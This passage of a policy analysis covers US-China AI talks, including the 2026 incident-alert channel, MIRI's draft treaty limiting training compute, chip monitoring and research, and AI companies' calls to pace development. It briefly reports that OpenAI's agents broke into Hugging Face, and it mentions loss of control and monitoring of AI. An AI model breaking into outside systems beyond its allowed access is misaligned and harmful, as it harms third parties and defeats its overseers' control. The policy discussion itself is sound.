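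Each government also sees the other as a large part of the danger, as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes. Washington accuses China of extracting capabilities from American models, and Beijing accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026).

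In the earlier worked example, fear of a shared disaster favours restraint. Fear of a rival's victory encourages racing because it raises the value of coming first. Both governments have expressed some fear of a shared disaster and a great deal of fear that the other will win, so they would probably still choose to race. But they could both want to avoid going to war over a malfunction.

### Terms that made agreement easier

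Three features of the September deal probably made it easier to accept. This is an interpretation, since neither government has explained its reasons in these terms.

One was the name. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September he ordered a change to "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The American account of the summit said both leaders had agreed to use his term, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports. China's announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), kept "artificial intelligence". In the Chinese account of Shenzhen, Trump uses "super intelligence" and Xi uses "AI".

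Letting each side use its own word required no concessions and allowed Trump to present the dialogue as partly his creation. The separate wording saves face, much as the London treaty of 1930 let Japan and the United States each cite the cruiser ratio it preferred. The difference could matter later if anyone argues that an incident involved ordinary AI and not "super intelligence", but for now both governments treat the words as equivalent.

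The two countries also chose alerts over limits on development. A promise to report accidents does not slow any company down, so Trump could approve the channel and still tell voters that he had refused to slow AI development. Bessent used the same argument to defend the Shenzhen understanding, saying that it had "nothing to do with competition". An alert also helps both countries whichever is ahead, because neither gains from a war that starts by mistake. Limits would have required them to agree on how much the American lead was worth.

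The negotiators also left chip controls out of the New York talks, according to Greer, although Roytburg says looser controls were among Xi's main aims for the summit. Excluding the hardest dispute allowed the talks to finish in days and let the two governments keep talking while the dispute continued. On 16 November the US Commerce Department took new steps to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres, and the leaders still met three days later.

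If Washington will not discuss chips, it has less to offer in exchange for anything more demanding than a telephone call. In 1922, by contrast, Japan accepted a smaller navy partly because the United States agreed to freeze its fortifications in return. The quick agreement in September may therefore be a poor guide to how a negotiation over real limits would go.

### When to call, and who answers

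The published terms omit most of what officials would need in a crisis. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert.

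An example with invented numbers shows why these details matter. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into another country's military network. The victim at first thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It then either receives a message calling the breach an accident or hears nothing.

| How the channel works | Accidents reported in time | Attacks falsely reported as accidents | Chance of an accident, after a message | Chance of an accident, after silence |
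|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and mostly honest | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Slow | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |
| Fast, but attackers also use it | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A channel greatly reduces the victim's uncertainty if it is fast and honest, but hardly at all if it is slow. If attackers use the channel as readily as honest governments do, a message is useless without supporting evidence, such as records of what the agent did, and those records might reveal secrets about the model.

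The less obvious problem is that a victim can misread silence. In the first row, a victim that hears nothing will conclude that it is probably under attack. This conclusion is reasonable only if both governments agree on what they must report. If the sender considers an accident too minor to mention, the victim may take its silence as a sign of guilt. An unclear reporting threshold therefore becomes more dangerous as governments trust the channel more. EconoTimes cites a similar warning from Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

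The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem. They set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in writing in 1971 when to use it. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk. In 1987 they added permanent centres in both capitals to exchange notifications. A nuclear explosion is much easier to define than an AI incident, but the United States and China could start with a short list of incidents to report, such as any unauthorised AI intrusion into a nuclear command system.

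Researchers in both countries have proposed something close to this. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own and set up a dedicated military hotline. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. Both researchers take part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University that helps inform official talks. AsiaOne reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September.

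Staffing may be harder to agree on than thresholds. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on an existing military line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership decides how to respond, which can take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could escalate within minutes.

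Washington has a different difficulty because several American agencies share responsibility for AI, while in China the foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible. Bessent and He, who negotiated the channel, handle economic policy and would not normally take a military call at night.

Another gap is that a laboratory will usually learn of an incident before its government does, so an alert to Beijing depends on an American company first alerting Washington. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily submit their most capable models for government review before release. Misuse of downloadable models is even harder to detect. If someone in a third country misuses a Chinese model on private computers, Beijing and the developer may both be unaware of it.

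The threshold is vague enough that it may not cover the cryptographic findings. They involved no accident, so Washington could reasonably argue that they were not an incident. Yet a rival's sudden ability to break codes could cause alarm and miscalculation. Reporting that ability would also give up part of the advantage it provides, and a government has little reason to do that under a promise that nobody can enforce.

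### Is the channel worth having?

Lonergan points out that the September terms are not arms control, because they restrain neither country and include no enforcement or verification. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard the channel addresses a real problem, though it will be hard to tell whether it works until one of the countries needs it.

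Supporters see value in the contact itself. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said before the summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. She thought it would be enough for the leaders to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Xi acknowledged the danger in public, and Trump's government did so in writing, though Trump himself continued to call the fears a hoax.

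Others hope to build on the 2024 nuclear statement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other limits on either AI or nuclear weapons. Few actors would need to take part, and China and the United States already accept the principle. But such agreements would cover the military use of AI and not the development of frontier systems, so their success would not show that the two governments could agree to slow a race between their companies.

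The main reason to doubt the dialogue is how much it depends on the two leaders. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan expects distrust to hinder even modest exchanges, and suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information. The dialogue also grew out of a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). It has no exit terms, and either government could end it by not answering.

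Both governments had promised another exchange on AI in November, but two days before the Shenzhen meeting they had not announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding, with matching English and Chinese texts, would be stronger evidence of agreement than anything Bessent has said so far.

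## Drafted and proposed limits on frontier AI

Governments have not agreed to limit how capable AI systems may become, but researchers have drafted agreements that would do so. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft with fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The paper defines superintelligence as AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

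### A ceiling on training

Article I bans the development of superintelligence. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so Articles II and IV limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training, a quantity officials can count. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
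| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with advance approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The ceiling on training compute is deliberately low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it, though people could keep using those models. Training runs in the middle band would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, who would first check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. An American company would therefore need a Chinese inspector's approval for a run that $500,000 worth of chips could finish in little more than a week.

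Under Article III, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and they could add other members. A technical body would coordinate inspections and update definitions. Unlike the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would own nothing, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

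### Finding and watching the chips

Articles V to VII cover the specialised chips that train and run AI. The draft measures their computing power against Nvidia's H100, which cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it under monitoring at a declared site. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Parties would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

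Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is fairly practical because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the equipment to make them.

At declared sites, monitors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work to confirm that nobody was training a banned model. If the monitors could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

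### Restricting research

Limits on computing would weaken quickly if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft leaves unmonitored, would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. The same chips could train an equally capable model in eight months after one year of such progress, in 81 days after two years, and in 27 days after three.

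Article VIII therefore bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers work on better AI chips and on training spread across many small sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. To verify compliance, Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

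The ban on research is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Developing a better algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers, so it is harder to detect than a data centre, which uses a noticeable amount of electricity. Officials would also struggle to separate forbidden work from harmless work, as they do when separating weapons research from vaccine research. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include the ban because the limits on chips would not last without it.

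### Inspections, force and withdrawal

Article X of the draft would give a government 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site and cap such visits at 20 per country each year. But the Council must approve every visit by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on paper, because an accused government cannot veto a challenge inspection. The draft relies more on American and Chinese intelligence agencies, and it promises asylum to whistleblowers.

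Article XI gives an accused government five days to explain itself. Article XII lets any party respond to credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Article XIII lets the technical body test new models, and Article XIV lets the Council amend the agreement for all parties. Smaller countries could attend a review conference every three years but could not stop an amendment. Governments that resent rules written by the great powers would probably object to this.

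Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration but lets a state withdraw by citing extraordinary events and giving twelve months' notice. During those months the departing state must remove or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other parties could still attack its facilities later if it worked towards superintelligence. These terms protect the remaining parties by removing most of what a state might gain by leaving, but they would make signing much harder for the United States, which has the most computing power to lose. A government determined to leave might also keep its chips despite the requirement. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

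### Lighter designs

The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would pause development only if the danger became unacceptable. Developers who used more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause. Governments could join without immediately pausing development, which makes this treaty easier to sign than the MIRI draft. But the institutes would have to recognise the danger in time and order a pause when the most advanced systems looked most valuable.

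*Treaty-Following AI* instead proposes building compliance into the AI. Governments would use agents that follow their instructions unless that would break a chosen treaty. This might reduce the need for intrusive monitoring and make loopholes harder to exploit. The approach suits commitments about how governments use AI, such as not using it to attack a rival's power grid. It would do less to limit AI development, and each side would still need proof that the other had not swapped in an agent without the restriction.

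MIRI's *Summary* presents the full draft as the last in a series of gradual steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Next, they would open secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Finally, they would negotiate limits that both could verify. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of the second step, but the two governments have not agreed to announce training runs.

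### Pacing proposals from inside the companies

In 2026, people building frontier AI began asking for limits on it. In June, Anthropic CEO Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than the political system. He wanted mandatory tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

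The same month, Anthropic warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, and called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for a share listing only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The warning could still be right, but a pause could benefit a company already near the front, which is a reason to want outside checks on any pause.

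On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract so many signatures.

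The US government can restrain American companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. Nobody has comparable power over companies in several countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among company leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

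OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people want) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki proposed such limits in November, with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits and require safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

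Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) also reports that he warned a cap on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards high-scoring answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same prediction score, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own index of ability.

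The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by limiting every stage of training, including reinforcement learning. But frontier AI still has no measure as widely accepted as battleship tonnage was in 1921.

### Why the number of developers matters

Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the others. Each then has a 98 percent chance of not causing one that year, so the chance of at least one disaster among n developers is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

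| Developers | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 26.1% |
| 7 | 13.2% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 63.6% |

Of the seven leading companies named at the start of this account, three are American and four are Chinese. If the American companies stopped but the Chinese ones did not, the yearly risk in this example would fall from 13.2 to 7.8 percent. To keep the combined risk from ten developers to 2 percent a year, each would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.2 percent.

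Companies use similar methods, so their risks would not be independent. One hidden flaw might affect all their models, in which case an extra developer would add less danger than the table shows. But an extra developer could also add more danger, because a company with more rivals may spend less time on safety. The example also assumes every developer is equally dangerous, but a careless one near the frontier could add more risk than several cautious ones.

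### Who would have to sign

The agreement could not work without the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The agreement would also need the places that control the chip supply, mainly Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan could not easily join as an ordinary member because its status is disputed, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and it could do something similar for chips.

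A handful of governments might be enough at first, but open models make the group larger because anyone who has downloaded one can train it further. Each powerful open model released before an agreement gives more people a model to build on. The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would be hard to enforce, since 16 unmonitored H100s could reach it in about ten weeks.

Reducing the computing needed for training would have a similar effect. If it kept falling threefold each year, a model that now takes a hundred times the draft's ceiling would fit under it in a little over four years. Countries and companies with few chips would then matter, and the original members would have to persuade or restrain many more of them. How many signatories the agreement needs therefore depends heavily on whether the research ban works.

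Hidden sites are a more immediate problem. The table shows how easily governments could find a cluster, in Scher and colleagues' judgement, and how long the cluster would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if its chips ran at half their top speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Chance of finding it | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Intelligence agencies could probably find it | 28 hours |
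| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Finding it may be quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | No monitoring required | 2 years |

A cluster of 1,000 chips, which governments might not find, could therefore carry out a banned run in less than two weeks. The ceiling would still be useful, because going far beyond it would take many more chips or much more time. But a country could cheat on a modest scale, and its rivals would know it could.

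### What inspectors could check

| Limit | What is possible now | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Very large data centres | Satellites and power records reveal them, probably within weeks | Little more needed |
| New chips | Inspectors could watch the few factories that make advanced ones | Agreed tracking methods |
| Small clusters | Police could use sales records and informants, with gaps | Better records of who owns chips |
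| Training at declared sites | Inspectors could check it with constant physical access | Secure chips that report their own use |
| Work done by existing models | Unclear | Research on monitoring |
| Banned research | Interviews, audits and whistleblowers would catch some of it | More informants |

With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one (inference). Inspectors could therefore prevent most large training runs while allowing inference by requiring slow cables. To check remotely, they would need chips that report their activity and resist tampering. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough against a capable state would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. They think fitting the technology to existing chips would take another one or two years if governments already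 knew where the chips were. Reliable remote checks may therefore be three to seven years away, and until then governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

The draft also lets inspectors concentrate on training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not seem able to speed up AI development much. By June 2026, as Amodei wrote, models were producing most of the code at major AI companies. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can automate much of AI research, an agreement must also control inference, with more invasive checks. An agreement signed now might already need those checks.

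### When to loosen the limits

A relaxation condition is a requirement that, once met, loosens an agreement's limits. Finke considers which conditions would suit a computing ceiling signed by China and the members of NATO, and judges them by four criteria. A condition should accurately show whether the danger has fallen, even if companies try to game it. It should be verifiable, leaving no doubt about whether the parties have met it. It should also preserve sovereignty by leaving each government a plausible way out, and it should have worked in earlier treaties.

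| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
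| Leave the condition until later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first among four tests, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, but does not calculate scores. If the tests have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, and grades of high, medium and low count as 3, 2 and 1, preparedness scores highest with 23. The absence of incidents scores 21, and no other graded condition scores more than 19.

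Preparedness means progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI. It is hard to decide how much progress is enough. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total, and no one broke its defences in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke all ten within five days. A government that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have loosened the limits too soon.

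Incidents are easier to count, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one on purpose. A period with few incidents under the limits would also be weak evidence of what would happen without the limits.

Finke therefore recommends starting the limits immediately and deciding later what conditions would allow them to be relaxed. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

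A deadline gives the parties a reason to do the work, and a government can sign without committing itself for decades. But the end date favours whichever party most wants to race, because that party can refuse both the conditions and the extension. Developers might also spend the fifth year preparing to restart. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of parties approve the next phase, which would make it harder for a single holdout to block it, though the United States and China would both insist on being in that group. Five years may also be too short to develop and install secure chips.

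### Four months' notice

Finke would let a party withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The parties should be free to respond before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes twelve months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four, so Finke chose four months to be cautious.

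The calculation leaves no time for the parties to discover the project and decide what to do. If the outsider needs B months to build, and the parties need D months to discover the project and decide, they will be free by the time the outsider finishes only if the notice period is at most B − D months.

| Outsider's building time | Time to notice and decide | Longest notice that frees the parties in time |
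|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 0 | 4 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | None |

The four-month figure is therefore right only if the parties notice the project on its first day or if construction takes longer than the record time. Starting late might not matter much, since the parties would probably begin with better models and more experienced researchers.

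The building time also depends on how high the limit is. Finke assumes a limit close to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The MIRI draft's limit is so low that 1,000 chips could reach it in 12 days, and an outsider could house them in an existing building. With a limit that low, no practical notice period would be short enough, and the parties would have to rely on controlling the supply of chips.

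The calculation also leaves out the states that stay, which need time to react to a departure. A departing state may already have the data centres it needs. The twelve months in the MIRI draft, together with the duty to give up chips, protect the states that stay. Four months may still be a reasonable compromise, but building times alone do not justify it. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

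### Objections and replies

Any ceiling on computing is partly arbitrary, because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose a low ceiling that the technical body can change. Uncertainty about the danger point usually ruined cooperation in the laboratory games, but it did not prevent the ozone agreement. The stronger objection is that a low ceiling, though safer, requires governments to give up more to avoid a danger they may not believe in.

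Critics also say that the draft has no good plan for ending the halt, and that its research ban could slow the safety work needed to end it. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the limits, including years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Supporters add that a permanent body could judge the evidence better in ten years than drafters can today. That is reasonable, but the draft sets no date for a decision and the Council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely. Under Finke's deadline, the limits could instead end before anyone has shown that lifting them is safe.

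Another worry is that cautious countries would hand the lead to reckless ones. MIRI replies that countries outside the agreement could not get far without advanced chips, and that their existing chips would wear out. Members would refuse to import outsiders' AI services and would offer newcomers access to supervised computing. They would also bar their citizens from helping with banned research abroad, and pay former AI developers to do safer work so that fewer would move to non-member countries. These measures resemble the trade bans and the fund that brought reluctant countries into the ozone agreement.

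This answer works well for a small country but badly for China or the United States. China is developing its own chip industry, and neither country could easily cut off the other's supply of hardware. The United States leads by only months, so it would lose less from a mutual halt than the objection suggests. But a government that expects AI to start improving itself may think a lead of a few months is decisive.

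Enforcement could also start the kind of conflict an agreement is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues answer that states would probably attack a superintelligence project anyway if they were frightened enough, and that written rules would make their response more predictable. An attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit the damage and stop once the threat was gone. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but either of its two members could veto a finding against itself.

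A country would find it hard to keep a promise not to retaliate after a strike on its own territory, and countries outside the agreement would never have made that promise. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. But inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after those attacks, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The threat of force might deter a small country or a company, but it would be much less believable against China or the United States.
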